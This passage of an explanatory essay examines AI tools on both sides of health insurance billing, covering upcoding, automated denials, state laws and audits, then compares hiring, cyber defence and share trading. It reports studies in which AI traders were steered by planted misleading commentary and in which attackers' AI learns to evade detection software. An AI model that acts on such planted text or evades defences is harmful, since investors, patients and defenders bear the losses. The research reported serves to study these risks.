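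Audits nearly eliminated upcoding. As the chance of an audit rose, the upcoding rate fell from 85.1 to 0.3 percent among teams driven mainly by profit, and from 63.6 to 0.1 percent among teams that weighed profit and quality equally. But the teams still cared just as much about profit, so when audits closed off this source of income, their preference for easy patients more than doubled.

Bonuses caused a similar problem. The administrator paid them according to a performance score that counted health as well as waiting times, rejected patients and costs. As the bonuses grew, high scores increasingly went to the teams whose patients gained the least health.

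Wang and colleagues then had a language model search for better rules. The best set eliminated upcoding, cut the share of patients turned away from 6.8 to 3.3 percent, and kept about three-quarters of the money that the profit-seeking rules had brought in. I would not read much into this result, because the search could also change the formula by which the simulated staff weighed money against honesty when choosing codes, which a real administrator can't do. The winning version contained a huge penalty for exaggerating beyond a certain point.

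The rest of Medi-Sim also calls for caution. Wang and colleagues did not fit it to data from any real hospital. The teams follow fixed formulas instead of working out their best response, and the hospital's own administrator, not an insurer, sets the rules. The "more than doubled" result is not a forecast, but the simulation does show how an audit could succeed by its own measure and still harm patients.

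Researchers could test this by comparing hospitals before and after an insurer begins to audit their severity codes. If the pressure moves, these hospitals should start to admit fewer complicated patients or make them wait longer. Planned operations would be best to study, because hospitals have more choice about those patients than about emergencies. The researchers could use laboratory results from before admission to measure how ill the patients were.

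### Agents that make the same mistakes

One might hope that the errors of many different AI tools would average out across thousands of hospitals. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a reason to doubt it. If N tools each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two tools is ρ, the variance of their average error is

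(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Averaging across more tools reduces the error that is independent from tool to tool, but not the error the tools share. If each tool's typical error on a claim is $100 and the errors are independent, the average error across 100 tools is typically about $10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about $71, and adding another thousand tools barely reduces it.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 share-trading scenarios and compared the part of each decision that was not a response to the gap between the share's price and its true value. More capable models were more alike in this part of their decisions. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so a regulator could not solve the problem just by requiring hospitals to use different vendors.

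Acting alike can also be useful when the models have accurate information. In simulated markets where they did, prices stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced random ones. But when every model received the same misleading commentary, a market of only AI traders had pricing errors five to seven times as large as a market of only random traders.

Ross and colleagues argue that the idea applies to medical billing but do not test it. Coding tools at many hospitals might misread the same ambiguous rule in the same profitable way, and insurers' tools might all reject the same kind of valid claim. Peer comparisons like Cigna's would miss the hospitals' shared misreading.

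A mistake shared by both sides would be even worse for the inspection game. If the insurer's reviewing software accepts the same weak evidence as the hospital's coding software did, it will approve the false code. In the example with a $100 gain and a $100 penalty, deterrence fails completely once audits miss more than half of the false codes, no matter how little the audits cost. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier test of more than 350 language models, which agreed on roughly 60 percent of incorrect answers.

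Billing may differ from trading because a coding tool can check its answer against written rules and laboratory results. To test this fairly cheaply, researchers could take a few hundred charts that independent doctors have already coded, run them through the main coding and reviewing tools, and count how often a reviewing tool accepts a false code that a coding tool proposed. They should also include charts where the correct code looks unusual, to see whether the reviewing tools all reject the same valid claims.

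## Which rules could change the outcome?

State legislators have mostly tried to control who may refuse or cut a payment. Other proposals would make insurers and hospitals disclose more, or change what they gain from exaggerating a bill or refusing a valid one. Most laws on AI are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects. For now, the best way to judge each rule is to ask how an insurer or hospital could obey it without changing what it does.

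### A clinician must decide

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician may do so, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

California's medical association sponsored SB 1120 to keep physicians in charge of coverage decisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1120* (2024). Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement that a clinician give final approval. But California already allowed only clinicians to issue medical denials, so the bill changed the rules for the software more than it changed who signs them, and it sets no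 minimum time for a review.

At least nine states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, if one combines the lists in Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Many of them forbid an insurer to deny care solely on the basis of AI. An insurer can apparently satisfy such a law by having software recommend a denial and a doctor agree to it. Some laws go further:

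| State | Starts | What the law allows and forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | July 2026 | AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for a medical denial |
| Georgia | January 2027 | AI may automate tasks but can't be the sole basis for a coverage decision |
| Utah | January 2027 | Insurers must disclose AI use, and reviewers of denials must use independent medical judgment |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Software may flag a claim for downcoding, but a person must make or review each cut |

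A doctor's signature on a denial means little if the doctor spends only seconds on the review. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, which adds up to about 100 hours. If a law required ten minutes for each, the same reviews would take 50,000 hours. At $150 an hour, each review would cost $25, so denying a $20 test would no longer save the insurer money.

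Expensive care would get much less protection. CVS estimated that each denied admission saved it about $11,000, so $25 would hardly change the incentive to deny one. A doctor could also leave the file open for ten minutes without reading it.

Mello and colleagues call this problem the "toothless human-in-the-loop". They want insurers to attest that clinicians judge complex requests without an AI summary that recommends denial. But an attestation would be hard to check at a large company, such as the insurer they cite that has 1,000 AI tools.

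Regulators could test the reviewers by adding claims to their queue that the software recommends denying but that independent doctors have agreed the policy covers. If reviewers sign nine out of ten of those denials, their review is not protecting patients. Regulators could also show the recommendation to only half of the reviewers, chosen at random, to measure how much it sways them.

Medicare Advantage has had similar rules on individual circumstances and clinician review since 2024, but Mello and colleagues point out that insurers do not have to set up a process to ensure they comply. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rules changed how often coverage ends on or near the day predicted by software.

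Deadlines are much easier to enforce than rules requiring a reviewer to think about each case, because an agency can check a deadline from timestamps but has to reopen the file to find out whether the reviewer thought about it. CMS found that Vertix Health, a contractor in its WISeR trial, had missed the required 72-hour turnaround, according to Manatt Health.

### Limits on downcoding and upcoding

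An Indiana law backed by the state medical association has restricted both insurers and providers since July 2026. Insurers may not downcode a claim on the basis of software alone without reviewing the patient's record, according to Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026). Providers may not use AI to submit a claim unless a clinician or someone else involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it. The rule for providers looks weaker, since a billing clerk could probably comply without opening the chart.

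The same law generally stops insurers from reclaiming a payment after 180 days, down from two years, except in cases of fraud. The Indiana Dental Association welcomed the change because it protects practices from unexpected demands. But the shorter limit gives insurers less time to find false codes, so they may check more claims before paying, which would make honest providers wait longer.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0568* defines downcoding as an insurer changing the service code on a claim so that it pays less. Illinois will forbid downcoding based solely on diagnosis codes, which probably rules out automatic cuts like Cigna's R49. The law presumably wouldn't stop an insurer from leaving the codes alone and negotiating a lower price for every level 4 visit, which would hurt doctors who had never exaggerated a bill.

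A North Carolina bill would ban AI designed to promote upcoding and make repeated violations an unfair trade practice. Providers that treat Medicaid patients would have to certify every year that they comply. The bill was still moving through the legislature when Manatt Health described it in mid-2026. Upcoding is already illegal, as News From The States notes, so the bill's main change would be to make software developers liable too.

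The definition of upcoding could matter a great deal. The North Carolina General Assembly's summary refers to a higher severity "than is supported by the clinical services rendered". Read literally, this might count a true diagnosis of anaemia as upcoding if nobody treated it. Carolina Journal's *Senate advances bill limiting AI in health care billing* describes a different test, which is whether the clinical record supports the code. A true but unimportant diagnosis would pass that test, as would much of the additional coding that insurers complain about.

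It would also be hard to prove what a developer designed the software to do. A clearer rule would require testing each coding tool on charts that independent experts have already coded, and counting the unsupported codes it removes as well as the missing ones it adds. A tool that only adds codes is likely to raise bills, whatever its developer intended.

### Plans that state laws miss

ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, probably prevents state AI laws from applying to most workers' health plans. Illinois's downcoding law explicitly excludes self-funded employer plans. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by Jennifer Oliva, notes that ERISA also limits what patients can recover.

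The Labor Department could help without a new law from Congress. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the department has not yet explained what this means when an insurer uses AI, according to KFF. The department could, for example, require a clinician to open the medical record before signing a medical denial.

A state also has more freedom to set rules when it is the customer. In September 2026, Connecticut announced AI rules for its own employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Private employers could write similar terms into their contracts with the companies that run their plans, but some may hesitate because they would pay for any extra care approved under those terms.

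The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws in general. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this. As of late November 2026, none of these efforts had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

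The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers, such as outside audits and incident reports. But it would keep state rules for companies that use AI, and laws on coverage decisions mostly regulate use. The National Health Law Program is more worried in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. An insurer that builds its own software might avoid state rules by claiming to be a developer. For now, ERISA leaves far more people unprotected than any federal AI policy does.

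### Publishing more about denials and AI

Utah will require insurers to publish how often they approve and deny prior authorization requests. Customers can use the published rates to compare insurers, but an insurer can improve its rate without approving anything it used to refuse. Suppose an insurer refuses 80 of 1,000 requests, or 8 percent. If it starts to require approval for a routine service and approves all 1,000 of the new requests, its denial rate falls to 4 percent. If it instead stops requiring approval for a service that accounted for 110 of the original requests, all of which it approved, its denial rate rises to about 9 percent, even though patients are better off.

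Dozens of insurers signed a pledge in June 2025 to improve prior authorization, and their trade group AHIP says they have since eliminated 6.5 million authorizations, an 11 percent reduction. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that some insurers no longer plan to do everything they promised. Greg Murphy, a physician and Republican congressman, said the pledge has "no teeth".

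AHIP's figure measures how much paperwork insurers removed, but not whether the remaining decisions became more accurate. Refusals per 1,000 members would be a better measure than refusals per request, because neither change in the example would affect it. Insurers should report it separately for each type of care, since UnitedHealthcare's overall rate hid a steep rise for nursing facilities. They should also report downcoding, which denial rates don't count.

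Overturn rates are easy to manipulate too. If regulators punished insurers for high rates, an insurer could reject more appeals, or reverse denials informally before patients appeal. Reversals by outside reviewers would be harder to influence, but few cases reach outside review.

Several states also require insurers to disclose that they use AI. Maryland insurers must report every quarter whether they used it in making denials, according to the American Medical Association, and Alabama, Minnesota and Utah require insurers to tell patients that they use it. Mello and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, and want regulators to make insurers disclose which tools they used, how they used them and what the results were.

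An insurer could satisfy a weak disclosure rule by printing "we may use AI" on every letter. Such a notice would not have helped the plaintiffs who sued Cigna over its claim-review software, PxDx, and then learned that the software had not evaluated their bills.

Doctors also want insurers to give detailed clinical reasons. In a 2025 survey by the American Medical Association, 61 percent feared that AI would worsen denials of necessary care, according to Undark (2026). If an insurer writes "no record of six weeks of physical therapy," the doctor can check the reason and knows which document to send. She can't do that with "not medically necessary." Because a language model can write a plausible reason for a bad denial, the letter should also identify the evidence for the reason.

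Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit, though the insurer may still not know. Marking the claim would make it much easier to study whether AI scribes raise visit levels, but insurers might then downcode every marked claim. Sending the information to a regulator or independent researchers instead would avoid that problem.

Doctors complain that insurers keep their downcoding rules secret. Insurers should publish their clinical standards but can reasonably keep secret how they choose whom to audit. Doctors could use a published standard for a level 4 visit to bill correctly. But if Cigna announced that it reviews doctors who bill more than 60 percent of visits at level 4 or 5, a clinic at 45 percent would learn how far it could raise that share without triggering a review.

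### Linking the two sides' records

From 2027, a federal rule will require some insurers to provide electronic links that let providers look up the insurer's requirements, send prior authorization requests and receive the answers. This should prevent many of the denials that League and colleagues attribute to differences between insurers' rules. In the earlier knee scan example, the doctor might see through the link that she needs to include the other clinic's therapy records before she sends the request.

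The links will help less when both sides have the same facts but interpret them differently. If an oxygen reading is borderline, sending the chart faster will not settle whether the patient had respiratory failure, and each side's software will have more data to support that side's interpretation.

KFF warns that companies could also capture the shared data to train new AI tools. A hospital's software could learn which phrases get a request approved, and an insurer's could learn which missing details justify a refusal. A Medicare Advantage insurer might also search the records it receives for diagnoses that raise its members' risk scores. Mello and colleagues warn that software that predicts appeals learns from the insurer's past behavior, which can give the insurer a reason to keep denying the same requests.

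California partly limits this. Insurers there may ask only for the information they reasonably need to make a decision, and may not use patient data beyond its stated purpose. An insurer could still state a broad purpose, so a rule would have to name the forbidden uses, such as searching for new diagnoses. The federal privacy law HIPAA doesn't directly cover many of the technology companies that might handle the data.

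The federal requirement has not yet produced results, and Optum's pilot at Cleveland Clinic covered only drugs. Researchers could compare appeals and coding between providers that connect early and those that connect later. Denials and appeals should both fall if the links mainly clear up misunderstandings. If the links mainly supply better arguments, appeals may continue while notes get longer and codes more severe.

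### Paying for severity only with evidence

One possible rule is that an insurer would pay extra for a complication only if test results or treatment support the diagnosis. The Blue Cross insurers would probably like this rule. Hospitals say their patients are sicker, and would probably resist it.

If the rule accepted any treatment as evidence, hospitals could get round it cheaply. Medicare pays about $1,200 more for pneumonia with a minor complication, and a hospital could prescribe iron tablets for far less. Requiring an expensive treatment would be worse, because it would reward unnecessary care.

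Test results are better evidence when the hospital would have done the test anyway, as with haemoglobin after a caesarean. But staff can influence some results, such as by measuring a patient's oxygen before they treat her rather than after. Some complications have no simple test, so hospitals that treat many patients with them would lose money unless the insurer accepted other evidence.

The nearest precedent is Medicare Advantage's V28 model. Its early results are encouraging for rules that remove the extra payment for particular codes, but they aren't direct evidence for this rule because V28 did not require proof of treatment.

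### Cutting everyone's prices

A simpler response to added codes is to cut all prices by the same percentage. This can protect the budget, but it barely reduces what one hospital gains by adding a code. Suppose 1,000 hospitals of equal size share a fixed budget, and one of them adds codes worth $1 million. If the insurer recovers the money by cutting everyone's prices, that hospital loses only $1,000 of its gain. Medicare's 5.9 percent cut for its private plans has the same weakness.

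An insurer could instead base each hospital's price cut on that hospital's own coding growth. If it took back half of the resulting revenue, recoding a pneumonia stay from a minor to a major complication would bring the hospital about $1,800 instead of $3,600. But a hospital whose patients really had become sicker would also lose half of the extra money meant for their care. The insurer could exempt such a hospital if independent chart reviews confirmed the change.

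### Penalties and random audits

California can fine an insurer for each failure to follow SB 1120, but most of the law's requirements concern procedure, and the fines go to the state. A penalty for each wrongful denial would give insurers a stronger reason to get decisions right. The penalty might have to be large, since in the inspection game it came to about $7,700 for a $1,000 claim at the 2024 appeal rate.

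If the penalty for an overturned denial went to the doctor, she might gain by leaving out a test result and sending it only with the appeal. The penalty should therefore apply only if the records the insurer had, or could easily have requested, already justified the care. An outside reviewer would have to decide, because an insurer that judged its own appeals could avoid penalties by rejecting them. Paying the patient instead would give her a reason to appeal, though it would help patients who are too ill to appeal the least.

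Random audits could find wrongful denials that no one appealed, as well as upcoding by hospitals that code the same way as others nearby. Each year, independent doctors could check a random sample of 400 denials from every large insurer and 400 claims from every large hospital system. At $150 per chart, this would cost $60,000 per organization.

Hospitals could still prepare for these audits by writing fuller notes, so the auditors would need laboratory results and, for office visits, a sample of recordings. The auditors would have to collect those recordings before health systems delete them. Even a perfect sample of denials would miss patients whose doctors never requested approval because they expected a refusal.

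A regulator could publish the error rates or attach financial consequences to them. Publication alone might influence employers choosing an insurer. Applying an error rate to all of a company's payments would be a much stronger deterrent, but a court struck down on procedural grounds CMS's attempt to do this in Medicare Advantage. Congress could authorize it explicitly. Hospitals and insurers might each welcome audits of the other, so a law covering both might be easier to pass.

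### Payments that depend less on codes

In *Payers, Providers Can Curb The AI Arms Race In Revenue Cycle*, Lu, Winter and colleagues at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman recommend contracts that do not require insurers and providers to agree on every transaction. For example, an insurer could pay a clinic a fixed monthly sum per patient, or pay the same price for level 3 and level 4 visits. They report no measured effects.

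A single price of about $116 for those visits would end the dispute over Cigna's $41 cut. But a clinic would earn the same for treating a sore throat as for treating a patient with diabetes and depression, so it might avoid the sicker patient or ask her to come back. A monthly payment would remove the reason to add visits but create a reason to provide too little care. If the insurer adjusted the payment for illness to prevent this, diagnosis codes would affect payment again, as they do in Medicare Advantage.

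CMS plans to try another approach with groups of providers in its LEAD model. According to Manatt Health, LEAD will replace the usual diagnosis-based risk scores with scores inferred by AI. Providers might find it harder to raise these scores by adding one code. But if the AI relies on doctors' notes or past treatment, providers can still raise their scores by changing what they write or ordering more treatment. A provider may also find it hard to show that its score is wrong.

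Another Medicare trial, ACCESS, began in July 2026 with more than 150 organizations. It links payment for managing chronic illness to patients' results, and pays at most $180 to $360 per patient a year. Severity codes should matter less, but participants could still prefer patients who are likely to improve. CMS could check for this by comparing test results from before the trial for patients who enroll and similar patients who do not.

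## What does this suggest for other markets where AI faces AI?

Job applicants, hackers and share traders also use AI against people who have AI of their own. Health billing suggests five questions about whether such a contest will waste money or improve decisions:

- Can anyone check the truth cheaply? A haemoglobin result can settle whether a new mother was anaemic, but no test can settle whether an office visit was level 3 or level 4.
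- Is the prize only a transfer? When a hospital and an insurer fight over a $3,600 complication code, nobody's treatment depends on it, so most of what they spend is waste. A review of whether a patient needs surgery can at least lead to a better decision.
- Does somebody else bear the loss? An insurer may approve bad claims with an employer's money, or stop paying for a patient who still needs care.
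- Can either side leave? An employer can hire another company to run its health plan, but a patient halfway through a nursing home stay can't easily change insurers.
- Can someone change the rules? Medicare removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes from its payment formula, and Maryland stopped Cigna's automatic downcoding.

### Job applications

A tailored job application used to be informative partly because it took time to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post a task and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*), so they need a quick way to choose.

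Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how well each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. This was a substantial advantage, since bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job.

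Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before AI and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. The total benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1 percent, partly because nobody had to spend time writing and the less able freelancers tended to have lower costs.

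*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines Freelancer.com's launch of an AI writing tool in April 2023. Only subscribers to the more expensive plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. After the launch, freelancers used the tool for 16.8 percent of all cover letters. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, including for letters written without the tool. People who still wrote their own letters therefore lost some of the benefit of doing so.

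GPT-4 came out a month before the tool and may account for some of the fall. But the fall was larger among experienced employers, as one would expect if they had noticed that good letters no longer meant much.

Employers relied more on freelancers' reputation scores instead, and the correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22 percent. This makes it harder for newcomers to get started. It may not help employers much either, since Galdin and Silbert found that reputation and other visible traits explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

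Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the tool's launch. Access to the tool seemed to raise a freelancer's chance of a reply by about 5 percent, though this result is fragile. If the number of jobs is fixed, one applicant can gain only at the expense of others. Clinics with AI scribes may similarly gain at the expense of clinics without them.

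Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, makes a similar argument about research assistants who apply to doctoral programmes. If a programme has 10 places and 20 strong applications, half of the strong applicants get in. If AI raises the number of strong applications to 80, only one in eight does. Wang's model contains no admissions data, but the arithmetic applies wherever the number of places doesn't grow.

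Using AI doesn't always get applicants more interviews. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

The Freelancer studies don't test what happens when employers use AI to read applications. AI probably wouldn't help much if every letter fits the job equally well, because the letters no longer contain the information the employer wants. The employer would need other evidence, such as a work test.

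*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a test that rewards both routine work, which AI makes easy, and creative work, which depends on the applicant's own ability. The test can still identify able applicants if the creative part matters enough. Once AI makes routine work productive enough, all applicants concentrate on it and their scores no longer show who is able.

To support the model, Qiu and colleagues examined nearly 1,500 programs from machine learning competitions. The stronger competitors used more creative techniques than the weaker ones but about the same number of routine ones. But the competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they don't show which techniques still require a person. An employer might have to keep rewriting the test as AI becomes able to do more of it. Watching applicants work, or paying a few of them for a short trial, would be more expensive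 but harder to fake.

### Cyber attack and defence

Hackers and the companies they attack can't agree on rules for their contest, and nobody can impose rules on both. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models how much each side invests in AI. The chance that the attacker breaks in is

q₀h ÷ (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

where q₀ is the chance of a break-in if neither side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment, δ is how much protection each unit of it gives, and s is how much useful information the defender has about threats. The attacker's AI raises h and also lowers δ, for example by learning to avoid the defender's detection software.

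Suppose q₀ is 20 percent, and δ and s both start at 1:

| What each side does | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 20% |
| Defender invests 3 units | 6% |
| Attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack | 11% |
| It also halves the protection from each unit of defence | 17% |

When a defender spends more on defences, the attacker gains more from evading them and so has a reason to spend more too. Similarly, in health billing, if an insurer relies more on reading doctors' notes, a hospital could gain more from software that writes convincing ones.

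The contest can still settle. Bono gives a sufficient condition for at most one outcome in which both sides invest. Each extra unit of the attacker's spending must strengthen the attack by less than the previous unit did, and δ, the protection from each unit of defence, must fall no faster than in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 + βa). Here a is the attacker's investment and β measures how quickly defences lose their value. With β = 1, δ falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its starting value as the attacker invests 1, 2 and 3 units. If it instead fell to a half, a quarter and an eighth, there could be several such outcomes, and the one the two sides reached might depend on where they started.

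Bono's proof has a gap because it assumes the attacker can anticipate the defender's response, although the two sides choose independently in the model. The conclusion still follows without this step when δ falls exactly as 1 ÷ (1 + βa), but it is less certain when δ falls more slowly.

A stable outcome can still be bad. If the attacker's AI weakens defences quickly, both sides may spend heavily year after year.

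Defenders can do better by sharing information. Suppose a company has one entry point, and a unit of attack raises the chance of a break-in half as much as a unit of defence lowers it. The company then grows to ten entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, but can't investigate any more warnings than before. If it treats each entry point separately, a unit of attack becomes five times as effective as a unit of defence. If it fully applies what it learns from each warning to every entry point, a unit of attack stays half as effective. With half as much sharing, a unit of attack is about 0.9 times as effective, so even partial sharing recovers most of the loss.

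Bono argues, without deriving it formally, that companies will spend too much on their own defences and share too little information about attacks. A company that becomes harder to attack may just send the attacker to another company, whereas information about a new kind of attack helps everyone who receives it.

Health insurers have a similar reason to share what they learn from audits. A hospital that suddenly codes anaemia in a quarter of births bills many insurers, and each sees only some of the claims. But sharing would also spread one insurer's mistakes to the others, and Bono's model assumes the shared information is useful.

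### The race for speed in trading

In share trading, firms were competing on speed long before language models, and there is much better evidence of the cost. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index trades in New York, and a futures contract on the same index trades in Chicago. When the price of one jumps, offers to buy or sell the other are out of date for a few thousandths of a second. Trading firms race to accept these offers before the firms that posted them can cancel.

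Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, explains why a firm can lose this race even if all the firms are equally fast. Suppose ten firms see the jump, and one of them has posted an offer. That firm tries to cancel while the other nine try to accept. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the firm trying to cancel loses nine times out of ten. To cover such losses, firms widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay the difference.

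A company spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete. As in the contest model of a disputed bill, equal improvements largely cancel out, but any firm that doesn't buy them risks falling behind.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimated that races between high-frequency traders are worth about $5 billion a year in global share trading. The study used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary trading records leave out. Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute. The average race was worth only about £2, so an investor would hardly notice it. Cigna's $41 cuts to office visits could add up in the same way.

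### Changing what speed can buy

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them together at a single price. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals would have an advantage only if news arrived in the last 100 microseconds before the orders were filled, which would happen about one time in a thousand. Even then, firms that wanted the same shares would have to outbid each other.

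Taiwan's stock exchange provides a test in reverse, because it held auctions every five seconds until March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares its 100 largest stocks with Korean ones. Losses on out-of-date offers rose in Taiwan, as the theory predicts, and trading became more expensive for the most heavily traded shares. For less heavily traded shares, other costs fell by about as much as these losses rose. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, but the results were similar in periods further from the pandemic's start.

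Auctions also have a drawback, because prices can't react to news until the next one. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites a study that found continuous trading in Taiwan made shares in small and medium-sized companies easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But Taiwan's old auctions were five seconds apart, rather than the proposed tenth of a second, so they probably delayed prices much more.

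Exchanges have a reason not to adopt the remedy. According to Budish, American stock exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and almost nothing from trading fees. Indriawan and colleagues also found that continuous trading increased the volume of trades, which exchanges like. Budish thinks a regulator may have to push exchanges to change. Optum's position in health care is somewhat similar, since it sells hospitals billing software and sells insurers tools for checking bills.

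*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that auctions in Europe gained business between 2022 and 2025 while ordinary continuous trading declined. But according to Aldridge, when the European regulator reviewed these auctions in 2019, 99.9 percent of orders were tied to prices set elsewhere. The auctions therefore depended on the system they were supposed to replace, which weakens the trend's support for the proposal.

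The clearest case of a new rule reducing waste between automated rivals comes from Arbitrum, a blockchain that processes cryptocurrency trades. Traders once used software to send many copies of the same order, trying to get one in first, and paid a fee for each copy that failed. Arbitrum then began auctioning one-minute periods during which the winner's orders get a 200-millisecond head start. In *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, Capponi and Zhu (2025) found that redundant orders fell and the platform's revenue rose, compared with similar networks.

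The software still competes, but more of the money now goes to the platform and less to duplicate orders. Traders without the head start failed more often in contested trades. The change reduced waste, but it did so in a race between traders rather than a dispute about who was right.

None of these studies of hiring, cybersecurity or trading shows that automation on both sides reduced disputes. The closest example is in health care, where Optum reported 88 percent fewer appeals in its drug authorization pilot with Cleveland Clinic. The two sides exchanged information in that pilot, but high-speed traders have no reason to do so.

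### AI traders

Auctions can remove the advantage of speed, but they can't correct a mistake that every trader makes. In the September 2026 experiments by Ross and colleagues, AI traders kept simulated prices close to the true value unless they all read the same misleading commentary.

Each trader received a fairly accurate estimate of the share's value. The researchers moved the true value from $100 to $120 and later down to $90. In one version, every trader also read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. If the estimate was $120 and the price was $100, a trader who believed the comments would value the share at only about $92 to $96 and would sell when it should buy.

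Every order moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral. When they were misleading, only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did, compared with 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68 percent for Gemini. A longer wait between trades wouldn't help, because the traders would still be reading the same comments when the auction began.

These results probably exaggerate how easily commentary could mislead a real market. The comments told the traders to use the lower value, so the models were partly following instructions. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times, and all the AI traders in a run used the same model. Real firms also have different information and can lose their own money.

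Ross and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that medical billing could add a feedback loop in which hospitals' software learns to exploit an ambiguous rule, insurers train their software on the resulting claims, and that software learns to deny more claims, including valid ones. An insurer could reduce the risk by training its software on charts that independent doctors have checked.

### How the markets compare

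The answers for hiring, cybersecurity and trading are partly judgments, since the studies were not designed to compare markets:

| | Health billing | Job applications | Cyber attack and defence | Share trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the truth cheaply? | Often for test results, rarely for visit levels | Not from a letter, sometimes from a work test | A company can test its own defences, but new attacks are harder to spot | Quickly for an out-of-date offer, slowly for a company's true value |
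| Is the prize only a transfer? | Yes for most codes, no for treatment | No, because a good match makes both sides better off | No, because an attack can destroy more than the attacker gains | Mostly yes in the speed race, no when trading makes prices more accurate |
| Who else bears the loss? | Patients, employers and taxpayers | Newcomers and people who write their own letters | Customers and other targets | Ordinary investors |
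| Can either side leave? | Not easily during treatment | Yes, by using another platform or personal contacts | The attacker can, but the defender can't | Investors can sometimes use another exchange |
| Who can change the rules? | Governments, and insurers through contracts | Platforms and employers | Nobody can set rules that attackers will follow | Exchanges and regulators |

Hiring looks like the easiest of these contests to improve, because an employer can change its own test without permission and gains directly from choosing better people. Trading has a promising remedy, but the exchanges that could adopt it profit from the race. In cybersecurity, defenders have to rely on finding their own weaknesses and sharing information. Regulators have a lot of power over health billing, but it also has more people than the other markets who pay for disputes they take no part in.

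### Where health insurance is different

Medicare sets the price of a hospital stay in advance, so a hospital that wants more money has to change the code or the number of stays. In the other markets, prices can adjust when both sides use AI. Traders who expect to lose on out-of-date offers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and freelancers who can't show their ability through their writing have to compete on price. Private health insurers negotiate their prices, so the difference is smaller for privately insured patients.

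Health billing also has fixed rules, so a hospital's software can identify exactly which diagnoses raise the payment, and an auditor can identify exactly what to check. There are no such rules for what makes a good cover letter, and hackers look for methods that the defender hasn't thought of. Medicare's success in removing the payment for particular codes is therefore weak evidence that rule changes would work as well in hiring or cybersecurity.

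The patient is usually not a party to payment disputes between her doctor and her insurer, so fewer disputes don't necessarily mean better care. If a tool like the one Highmark and Abridge are developing offers 12 sessions of physical therapy instead of 18 and the doctor accepts, nobody files an appeal, even if the patient needed the other six.
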